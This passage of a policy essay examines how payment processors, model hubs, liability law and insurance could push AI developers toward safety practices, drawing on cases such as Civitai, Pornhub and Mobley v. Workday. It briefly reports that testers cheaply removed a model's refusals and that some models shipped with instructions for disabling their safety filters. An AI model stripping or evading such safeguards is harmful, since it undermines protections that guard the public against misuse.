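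Meanwhile, demand for deepfakes persisted. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared posting on several websites with estimates of posting without the legal and platform changes of spring 2025. On one site, weekly posts labeled as AI-generated rose by about 103 more than expected, while posts there labeled as fakes or celebrities showed no significant change. The study measures the combined effect of that spring's changes, so it cannot separate the effect of Civitai's ban.

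Payment pressure followed some of the content to a rival site. Many Civitai users moved to Tensor.Art, which in July 2025 announced "temporary" restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models because of its own payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A few companies process payments for much of the internet, so a site that accepts models banned elsewhere to win paying users may soon face the same demand, though an archive that charges nothing is less exposed to it.

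### Pornhub in 2020

Visa and Mastercard had already shown how much content a payment cut-off could remove. In December 2020 a New York Times column accused Pornhub, then the largest pornography site, of hosting videos of rape and child abuse. On December 10 both companies blocked card purchases there (Associated Press, *Visa, Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub*, 2020). Mastercard's own investigation had found unlawful content that violated its standards, according to *Mastercard, Visa, dump Pornhub following rape video exposé* (Vega, 2020).

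Pornhub stopped accepting uploads from unverified users in the same week. By December 14 it had also removed the videos those users had already posted, nearly 10 million of them according to Patriquin (2020), in *Pornhub purges millions of videos from unverified users*. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues report that the number of videos on the site fell from 13.7 million to fewer than 3 million, and that Pornhub later restored some. The mass removal came within four days of the card companies' decision, though the newspaper column alone might have forced some of these changes.

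Pornhub's traffic fell by 41% within a month, and much of it moved to other sites. Madio and colleagues compared daily traffic across websites and countries and found that, over six months, visits rose by 55% at small, less regulated sites and by 10% at Pornhub's mainstream competitors. The small sites started with fewer visits, so they may not have gained more in total. But some viewers ended up on sites that took less care than Pornhub now did.

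Pornhub and Civitai both removed a large amount of material within days of losing card payments or learning that they would. The Pornhub case had one advantage as a way to spread a safety norm, because a site can keep verifying uploaders as it receives new material. Civitai mostly had to delete material, and nothing in its announcements suggests that a processor asked it to test models before release or to report incidents.

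### Who decides what is unacceptable

Critics object that a payment company can destroy a lawful business without a hearing. Constitutional due process, which helped Anthropic in Judge Lin's court, applies to governments but not to card processors. Civitai said it spent nine months contacting every high-risk processor that would listen and found none willing to accept its main site.

Lawful work can disappear along with the harmful material. Fansly, a site where many creators sell adult content, banned sexual material involving furries (animal characters with human traits). It blamed payment processors for treating some of this material as simulated bestiality, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* criticized similar pressure on the game store Itch.io, but acknowledged that some of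 the Civitai models had caused real harm. When Pornhub removed about 80% of its library, it must also have removed many lawful videos whose uploaders had not proved who they were.

Defenders can reply that the people in the images did not get a hearing either. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic model may never learn who made it, and a lawsuit could take years while the copies spread. A payment processor can act within days, and it has a legitimate interest in not handling money from abuse.

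This reply justifies a rule against sexual images of real people made without their consent, but not a ban on Indiana Jones fan art or a fictional animal character. Processors could answer much of the objection by publishing specific rules, explaining why they cut off a site, and letting the site appeal. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might let it bring back some likenesses.

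Fairer procedures would give users more time to copy models, though. Civitai's users, for example, had a few weeks' notice of tighter rules, during which they could copy the models. A hub could reduce this problem by blocking downloads while it considered an appeal.

The objection also becomes more serious as a supplier becomes harder to replace. Another host was available to Civitai almost at once, so OctoML could not silence Civitai and had little power to make it safer.

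### What hubs and licenses forbid

In the study by Wang, Xu and Lin, all seven hubs with published policies restrict deepfakes of real people, hateful or extremist material, and infringement of intellectual property. Their policies differ on many other subjects, including violence and political misinformation.

A rule against misuse does not always cover the model that makes the misuse possible. Hugging Face bans sexual content created without explicit consent, but 404 Media found nothing in its policy that explicitly bans a model of a real person's face. Such a model can produce an ordinary portrait or a pornographic one, depending on the prompt. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about the re-uploaded models.

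Enforcement on Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, which do little good if users cannot tell what a repository contains. CivArchive's links led to 942 Hugging Face repositories, and about 80% of them had a blank description or none. Only 424 accounts had uploaded the files, which should make enforcement easier, since removing a few hundred accounts would remove much of the archive.

Hubs could also share hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from a file. If Civitai sent Hugging Face the hashes of every model it had banned, Hugging Face could find identical copies even under a false name. But changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, so this would catch careless uploaders more reliably than determined ones.

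A base-model license can impose a norm on everyone who builds on the model. In July 2025 Stability AI, which created the Stable Diffusion image models, banned people from using its models to generate sexually explicit content. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), Civitai stopped offering the affected models and 563 resources derived from them in its generator, and removed fewer than 6,000 images. But users could still download the 563 resources, and few had ever used them in the generator.

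The change did not affect the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL models or anything built on SDXL. Of the 22,135 harmful models whose base model Wang, Xu and Lin could identify, about 79% were built on Illustrious or Pony, which both derive from SDXL, or on early versions of Stable Diffusion. Civitai obeyed the license, but the license mostly restricted models that people were not using for this purpose.

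Safeguards that come with a model are even easier to avoid. Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in the study included a standard filter for harmful images, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

### Models on other people's machines

No host, processor or hub can switch off a model that someone runs on their own computer, and many image models fit on a home graphics card. Cloud providers have some power over the use of larger models, because few people own the necessary hardware. The 400 billion parameters of Arcee's Trinity take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes if a user compresses them to half a byte each. A powerful home graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so most people who want to run Trinity have to rent a machine or use a hosted service. A cloud provider could refuse to let them run it, but this would penalise Arcee's users and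 might not hurt Arcee.

A developer of open-weight models may depend very little on the companies that use them. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of three American companies that were using Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb was using versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

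Customers of an AI product may not know whose model it uses. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognized the original.

The chairmen also described how cheaply someone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released a model that could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Zhipu was already on the US government's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. The listing may have slowed Zhipu down, but the company still released what a US government institute called the most cyber-capable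 open-weight model so far (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

The chairmen made 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would address the tracing problem that let Moonshot go unnoticed, and it would help buyers who care about a model's safety as well as those who care about its country of origin.

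The proposed bans would probably change what American contractors use. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one would take up to six months. But the bans would put little pressure on developers who earn nothing from these users. The pressure could grow because some newer Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which would give the developers American revenue to lose.

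Even then, a ban based on nationality would give Chinese developers no reason to improve their conduct. It would exclude them however thoroughly they tested their models.

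## Liability for harm

When a company's product injures someone, a court can order the company to pay damages. A developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent the injury even if no customer, supplier or reporter asks about its safety practices. Viscusi, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, explains that if damages equal the harm, the firm bears the cost of the harm and so gains by making a safer product. In the decision rule, this pressure is *D*, the expected liability that a practice avoids.

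### What a practice saves in damages

Suppose a developer has a 0.4% chance each year of causing an accident that does $2 billion of harm, and a safety practice costing $2 million would cut that chance to 0.2% (all figures are invented). The practice would reduce expected harm by $4 million a year (0.002 × $2 billion), twice its cost.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its defective product causes, however careful it was. The developer's expected damages are $8 million a year without the practice and $4 million with it. *D* is therefore $4 million, and the developer adopts the practice.

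Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges often use a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Under this test, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the loss it would prevent times the size of that loss. A developer that skips the practice is therefore negligent and can expect to pay $8 million a year. A developer that adopts it pays nothing, even if the accident happens anyway, so *D* is $8 million. *D* falls back to $4 million if courts can tell which accidents the practice would have prevented and charge the developer only for those.

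Negligence law works best when a court knows what reasonable care looks like, which is hard to establish for a new technology. Lawyers often point to what other companies do. A norm that famous developers follow can therefore reach an obscure one, because a victim's lawyer can ask why the defendant skipped a test that its better-known rivals run. Following common practice is not always a defense, though. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply them.

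Under strict liability, the court does not have to answer this question. The developer also pays for harm that occurs even after it has taken every sensible precaution. If a product earns less than the remaining $4 million a year in expected damages, the developer does better to withdraw it, whereas under negligence a careful developer could keep selling it.

Neither rule depends on publicity. An injured person can sue without the large audience a campaign needs to hurt the company, as long as they can identify the developer and find a lawyer who thinks the case is worth bringing. The court can then order the developer to hand over internal test results that no reporter could obtain, and the developer loses money even if it settles confidentially.

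These calculations assume that victims always sue and win. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that economists assume rational actors, perfect information and courts that work properly when they prove that liability produces the right amount of care. If victims recovered their losses in only one case in four, perhaps because many never learned that an AI model was involved, *D* under strict liability would fall from $4 million to $1 million, and the developer would then not adopt the practice.

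### Developers with too little to lose

Now suppose the developer has only $100 million in assets. It cannot pay $2 billion, and its shareholders do not have to make up the difference, so an accident costs it at most $100 million. Cutting the chance of that loss by 0.2 percentage points saves it $200,000 a year, a tenth of what the practice costs, so the developer does not adopt the practice, although the public would still gain $4 million a year from it.

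Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. In this example, a developer would need $1 billion in assets before strict liability gave it enough reason to adopt the practice. Under negligence, it would need $500 million, provided that skipping the practice made it liable for every accident.

Under this rule, Arcee's financial incentive to adopt the practice grew quickly. With the same invented risks, the practice would have saved Arcee at most about $100,000 a year when it had raised only about $50 million. After its valuation reached $1 billion, owners who could lose all of that would save about $2 million a year, roughly what the practice costs. But victims could not collect $1 billion, because much of a start-up's valuation rests on hopes for its future, which a disaster would destroy.

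People are also less likely to sue a developer that has few assets. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the damages, so few would spend $1 million on expert witnesses to sue a company that has $500,000.

Some economic models suggest that a judgment-proof firm could take more care than this, because it cannot lose in bankruptcy what it has already spent on precautions. The effect is tiny here. With the practice in place, the firm has a 0.2% chance of an accident in which it would have lost the $2 million anyway, which lowers the effective cost of the practice by only $4,000.

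A large company can also limit its liability by handing dangerous tasks to a small separate firm, which has few assets and may have closed by the time anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this strategy for workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. The eventual damages can be huge, and the delay gives an employer time to avoid them. Changes to American liability rules in the early 1970s made the strategy more attractive, and Ringleb and Wiggins linked the new rules to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky sectors.

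That analysis covered the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. It did not follow individual tasks from large companies to small ones, so it is only indirect evidence that companies were shedding liability. New workplace safety regulations in the same period may also have affected who did dangerous work. Still, AI companies have a similar incentive. A large company could leave a risky product to a thinly funded subsidiary, or buy it from a start-up.

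For a large enough disaster, every developer is judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy.

### What happened when doctors became harder to sue

Medical malpractice offers a test of whether liability makes people more careful, because American states have changed their rules at different times. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages that patients could receive for losses such as pain and suffering.

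*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable adverse events in hospitals became more common after states capped noneconomic damages for malpractice. The study used hospital records from 31 states and combined 22 measures of patient safety, according to *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022). Adverse events rose by 16% relative to states that had not changed their rules, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%.

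This comparison removes the effects of nationwide changes in medicine and of lasting differences between states, but it cannot rule out another problem that affected the five states at about the same time. The measures are also only a rough guide to negligence, because most adverse events are not malpractice.

The US military has gone further than a cap. Active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care at military hospitals, though their family members can, and any patient can sue a civilian hospital. When hospitals on bases closed, some patients had to go elsewhere for reasons unrelated to their health. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these closures and legal differences to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the extra care given when patients could sue was probably defensive medicine, which protects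 the doctor from a lawsuit more than it helps the patient.

The military study shows what happens with no liability at all, which a study of caps cannot do. But military doctors who treat both soldiers and their families may practice the same way with both, which would hide part of the effect. A small increase in rare injuries would also be hard to detect.

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 pieces of evidence and concludes that caps on these damages generally do not worsen patients' outcomes. The Kentucky Hospital Association paid for the review, and hospitals benefit from caps, but it also reports contrary results. One study linked caps to more deaths from medical and surgical complications. Zabinski and Black found an increase in non-fatal incidents but no effect on mortality.

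Many of the studies found no statistically significant effect, which can mean that caps do no harm or that the estimates are too imprecise to tell. Needleman, who argues for raising California's cap, says that all but one of the malpractice reform studies in an earlier review had estimates that leaned toward worse care. A modest deterrent effect seems likely but unproven. Doctors may respond less to liability than an uninsured company would, because most have insurance that pays the damages.

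Liability could lead AI developers to act like doctors who order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. A developer might commission test reports that would impress a jury without making its model safer.

### Fewer accidents in older aircraft

In 1994 Congress barred lawsuits against manufacturers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this cutoff to study how liability affects accidents. Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the end of the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%.

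Once manufacturers were safe from lawsuits over these planes, only owners and pilots could change their behavior, because the manufacturers had designed and built the planes at least 18 years earlier. The fall in accidents therefore does not show that manufacturers became more careful. In an earlier version of the paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) found that owners flew exempt aircraft less often, especially at night, and that pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. People apparently took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer after a crash, though much of the fall in accidents came from flying less.

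The age cutoff is useful because it separates users' behavior from manufacturers' decisions, but for the same reason it cannot show whether manufacturers put less effort into the safety of new planes after 1994. For AI, the result mainly suggests that customers may take less care when vendors are liable. A bank that can recover every loss from its vendor, for example, has less reason to check what its chatbot tells people.

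Liability can also make a safer product too expensive to sell. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which reduced sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and the paper estimates that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

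These estimates attribute the whole collapse in sales to liability, although a recession and high interest rates also hurt aircraft makers in the early 1980s. Something similar could still happen in AI if liability costs raised accountable vendors' prices and customers switched to free models from developers they could not sue.

### Suing a vendor without a contract

People harmed by an AI product often have no dealings with its developer. A customer who uses a bank's chatbot deals with the bank, and a job applicant who fills in an employer's form deals with the employer. They may still be able to sue the developer. In 1916 New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer, and other American courts later accepted the same principle.

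But that principle developed around physical goods and physical injuries. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites an influential summary of American product liability law that defines products as "tangible personal property", a poor description of software. Some judges have been flexible. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app, in a case about a teenager's suicide. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no appeals court ruling on the point.

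Lawsuits over AI now involve more serious harm. Trout and colleagues contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. An AI system cannot be a defendant, so the victim has to show that a person or company is responsible. Mukherjee and Chang warn that an AI agent's independence can make this difficult. The user may have given the agent only a general instruction, and the developer can argue that it supplied a general-purpose tool and could not foresee what the agent would do.

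Purely financial losses are even harder to recover, because American courts often refuse to compensate them in negligence suits between strangers. A rejected job applicant usually has to sue under a specific law, such as a federal law against discrimination in hiring.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells personnel software to employers, including tools that compare applicants with job openings. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued the company in 2023, arguing that its tools disadvantage applicants because of race, age and disability. He did not claim that Workday was his employer or prospective employer, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

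His case instead rests on the word "agent", because federal discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed it the job of screening candidates. Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had made the decision. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the ruling was partly meant to avoid loopholes in liability. Otherwise an employer could hand its hiring decisions to a vendor that applicants had no way to sue.

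The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported Mobley's argument. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to stop using the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because it disadvantages a group, even unintentionally (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The order applied to federal agencies, so private plaintiffs such as Mobley could continue.

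In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 did. HR Dive reported that Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, citing two federal appeals courts that had agreed. Lin let the claims proceed. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she also let claims under California law proceed in June 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims.

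The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants with race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and asked Lin to split the age group into individual cases. In its filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that customers choose whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that most of the 15,000 people have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

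Applicants cannot see which Workday features an employer had switched on, which makes it hard to trace a rejection to the software. Workday says that people who applied to the 112 employers with a disputed feature described the same rejections and silence as those who applied to nearly 500 employers without one. This weakens the claim that any particular rejection came from the software, but it is poor evidence that the software is fair, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected whatever software the employer used.

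The classes matter because one applicant's damages may not cover the cost of proving how an algorithm works. If each applicant has to sue separately, most of them probably won't, and Workday's *D* will be much smaller. If Lin allows the classes, Workday could face claims from millions of people.

No court has yet found Workday liable for discrimination or ordered it to pay, so the case cannot show whether liability improves a vendor's practices. Even if Mobley wins, the ruling might not apply to every supplier. A supplier has to do part of the employer's job to count as its agent, and a developer that only provides a language model to a hiring software company could argue that it does not screen applicants.

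### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly defines software as a product. It requires member states to apply strict liability to software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985.

An injured person can sue the manufacturer without having bought anything from it. The person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Manufacturers still have some defenses,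 including that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

A criminal's involvement does not automatically protect the developer from liability. If a defect and another person's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim. Someone injured in an attack planned with a chatbot could therefore sue its developer, but would have to persuade a court that a model with weak safeguards is defective.

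Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but excludes property used only for professional purposes. If an AI system controlling warehouse machinery fails and starts a fire, an injured worker can claim compensation, but the company that owns the warehouse cannot use the directive to recover the cost of the building or its stock. A freelancer whose laptop burned could claim for it if they also used it privately.

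The directive also does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. Mobley could not use it against Workday, and a borrower could not use it against a bank whose model wrongly refused a loan. It therefore adds little to *D* for much of what business-to-business vendors sell. It matters more for medical software, vehicles and machinery, where failures injure people.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts a model is probably safe from claims. A company such as Arcee is a harder case, because giving a model away can help it sell related services, and the directive does not say exactly when that makes the release commercial. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, victims can sue the manufacturer. This gives the manufacturer a reason to test the model, but the model's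 developer may feel no pressure.

A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover compensation from that company. An injured person can still sue the software company directly. The provision may help start-ups win customers, but it weakens *D* for some of the companies that the fewest outsiders watch.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people whose claims depended on showing fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's failure to take care had caused the AI's harmful output. This could have helped victims of discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those victims can still bring claims under national laws, but they may have to prove what happened inside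 a system they cannot examine.

### American bills and state laws

In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would resolve much of the uncertainty about whether software counts as a product. People could sue developers over unsafe designs or inadequate warnings, and a company that substantially modified a system could also be liable.

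The RISE Act, which Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would reduce liability for some of the same developers by protecting them from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. This could improve disclosure by vendors that the public never hears about, but it would make a doctor more likely to bear the cost of a fault that only the developer could fix. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

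States have made narrower changes. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. The Connecticut law applies to employers, but it could also influence AI vendors, because an employer that cannot blame the software has more reason to ask how it was tested.

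A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 proposed strict liability for developers when their AI injured people who were not using it. This would cover victims whom neither a contract nor market pressure protects. But it would do little to change the behavior of a developer with few assets.

### Caps and indemnities

When a victim sues, the contract between the vendor and its customer usually determines which of them finally pays. A cap limits what one company can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Under an indemnity, one company promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

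Suppose a bank pays a vendor $1 million a year for a chatbot. Each year, the chatbot has a 10% chance of giving bad advice that costs the bank's customers $10 million, which they recover from the bank. The vendor could halve that chance by spending $200,000 a year on better testing. The table uses these invented figures to show how the contract changes the vendor's decision.

| Contract terms | Vendor pays | Bank pays | Yearly saving to vendor from testing |
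|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor covers the bank's full loss | $10 million | Nothing | $500,000 |
| Vendor's liability capped at one year's fees | $1 million | $9 million | $50,000 |
| Vendor promises full cover but has only $3 million | $3 million | $7 million | $150,000 |
| Bank bears the full loss | Nothing | $10 million | Nothing |

The vendor pays for the testing only under the first set of terms. With the cap, the bank would save $450,000 a year if the vendor did the testing, so it could offer to cover the $200,000 cost and still save money. The cap therefore turns pressure from liability into pressure from a customer, which is *S* in the decision rule. That pressure works only if the bank knows about the danger and can check that the vendor did the testing.

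A promise of full cover can mislead a buyer. The bank in the third row may believe it bears no risk and stop checking the chatbot's answers, as aircraft owners seem to have taken less care while they could still sue the manufacturer. The bank would not discover until after the loss that the promise was worth only $3 million.

A private contract usually cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed it. If the chatbot's advice physically injured a customer, the customer might be able to sue the vendor for the full harm, despite any liability cap the bank had accepted. The EU directive expressly prevents companies from using contracts to limit an injured person's claims under it. But if the bank had promised to indemnify the vendor, the vendor could recover the damages from the bank. A defense contractor may be able to avoid liability altogether through the government contractor defense.

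Indemnities can also spread safety practices when they come with conditions. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI products generate, provided that they use the built-in filters and other safeguards. Vendors could attach similar conditions to indemnities for other risks, but covering bodily injury or a large cyberattack could cost far more than covering a copyright claim, and a small vendor could not credibly promise to do it.

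## Insurance

A small vendor cannot credibly promise to pay for a serious injury, but an insurer can make that promise on its behalf. The insurer then risks its own money, so it has a reason to ask how the vendor tests its models even if no reporter or customer does. In the decision rule, this pressure is *I*, the amount the vendor saves on premiums by adopting a practice.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Insurers can counter this problem, called moral hazard, by charging risky customers more or making each customer pay the first part of any loss (a deductible). They can also inspect a customer's operations, refuse to cover companies that skip a precaution, and exclude some kinds of loss. Some insurers also pay for safety research.

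In a December 2025 paper, Trout says that insurance has a net regulatory effect when insurers' efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would probably gain business if governments acted on the idea, but it did not fund the paper.

Trout's model also implies that if a company already expects to pay for all the harm it causes, an insurer can at best restore the incentive to be careful that insurance took away. Insurance can make a company more careful than liability alone would only if something else, such as a lack of assets or an overconfident founder, was already making the company too careless.

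### What a premium can change

The judgment-proof developer in the liability example had $100 million in assets and a 0.4% yearly chance of a $2 billion accident. A practice costing $2 million a year would halve that chance but save the developer only $200,000 a year in expected losses.

Suppose a law now makes the developer buy $1.5 billion of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Adopting the practice cuts the premium from $6 million a year to $3 million. It also still saves the developer the original $200,000, because a $2 billion accident would exceed the cover and use up the developer's own assets too. The developer therefore adopts the practice.

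| Cover | Premium without the practice | Premium with it | Total yearly saving | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | $0.2 million | No |
| $1.5 billion, flat premium | $5 million | $5 million | $0.2 million | No |
| $1.5 billion, priced by risk | $6 million | $3 million | $3.2 million | Yes |
| $100 million, priced by risk | $0.4 million | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | No |

With a flat premium, victims could collect far more than the developer's $100 million, but the developer would be no more careful than before. A small policy would also do little to make the developer more careful, because in this example the practice pays for itself only once the cover reaches $900 million.

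A flat premium can even lead a careful company to drop a safety practice. Under strict liability, a developer with $3 billion in assets would adopt the practice because it saves $4 million a year, which is more than it costs. If the developer buys $1.5 billion of cover at a flat price, it would pay only $500 million of a $2 billion accident. The practice then saves it $1 million a year, which is less than the practice costs, so it stops.

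The insurer also needs to be able to check whether the developer has adopted the practice. The judgment-proof developer needs a discount of at least $1.8 million, or 60% of what the practice is worth to the insurer. An insurer that doubted the developer's word might offer less than that. It could instead make the practice a condition of cover, but it would still have to check that the developer was following it.

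All of this depends on the courts, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If victims recovered their losses in one case in four, the premium saving would shrink from $3 million to $750,000. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, also argues that insurance probably will not work without liability.

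### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Gas stations are the closest match to obscure AI developers. Many are small businesses that no reporter watches, and a bad leak from an underground tank can cost more to clean up than the station is worth. The gasoline can also seep into drinking water and harm people who never bought fuel there.

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks. They could buy at least $1 million of insurance per accident or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that did not charge more for tanks that were more likely to leak. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, and owners there turned to private insurers, which charged less for safer equipment.

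*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks at individual stations over 14 years. After Michigan switched from a state fund to private insurance, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighboring states that kept their funds. This prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Private insurance gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed.

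Other explanations fit the evidence less well. The federal requirement to protect old tanks against corrosion by the end of 1998 applied in every state, so it is unlikely to explain differences between states. Careful owners did not sort themselves into private insurance, since the state funds were subsidized and any owner who could use one had a reason to. The fine of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak should have discouraged most privately insured owners from hiding leaks to keep their premiums down.

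Every owner had to have some kind of cover, so the study compares risk-based prices with flat ones, not insurance with no insurance. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas oil and gas producers, which Trout cites, comes closer to the second comparison. Texas began requiring producers to post bonds, a form of insurance that made it harder to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, but they also produced less, and much of the work moved to larger firms with better records. A similar rule for AI might therefore drive out some small developers as well as make others safer.

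Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can influence small firms where two government tools do not. Fines after an accident fail because a small firm can declare bankruptcy, and direct orders to manage risk fail because firms ignore them. If a gas station ignores its insurer's advice, the insurer can raise the price or withhold the policy that the station needs to operate legally.

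### Boilers and reactors

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurance combined with inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded and killed more than 1,000 people. Its inspectors examined the boilers it insured, and it could refuse cover until the owner made repairs. The inspectors worked for the company that would pay for the damage if a boiler exploded, whereas the pollution auditors in Gujarat worked for clients who wanted good results.

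Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following century. Inspection by insurers can explain only part of this decline, because steel and boiler design also improved and states began to adopt engineering codes in the early 1900s.

Nuclear power needed more help from the government. Private insurers would not cover commercial reactors on affordable terms until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 clarified who was liable and committed the government to covering the largest losses. Insurers then pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which permanently employs nuclear engineers. It inspects each plant and adds a surcharge to the premium if the plant scores badly. According to Trout, its scores correlate with federal regulators' reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private, so its prices seem to reflect real differences in safety between plants.

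Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate was one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. High premiums can also reflect caution or a lack of competition, though, so the insurers may have been partly lucky.

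Neither result proves that insurance made reactors safer, because the plants also had a demanding federal regulator. The insurers' exposure is limited, and the most they will cover has not grown substantially since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

### Cyber insurance

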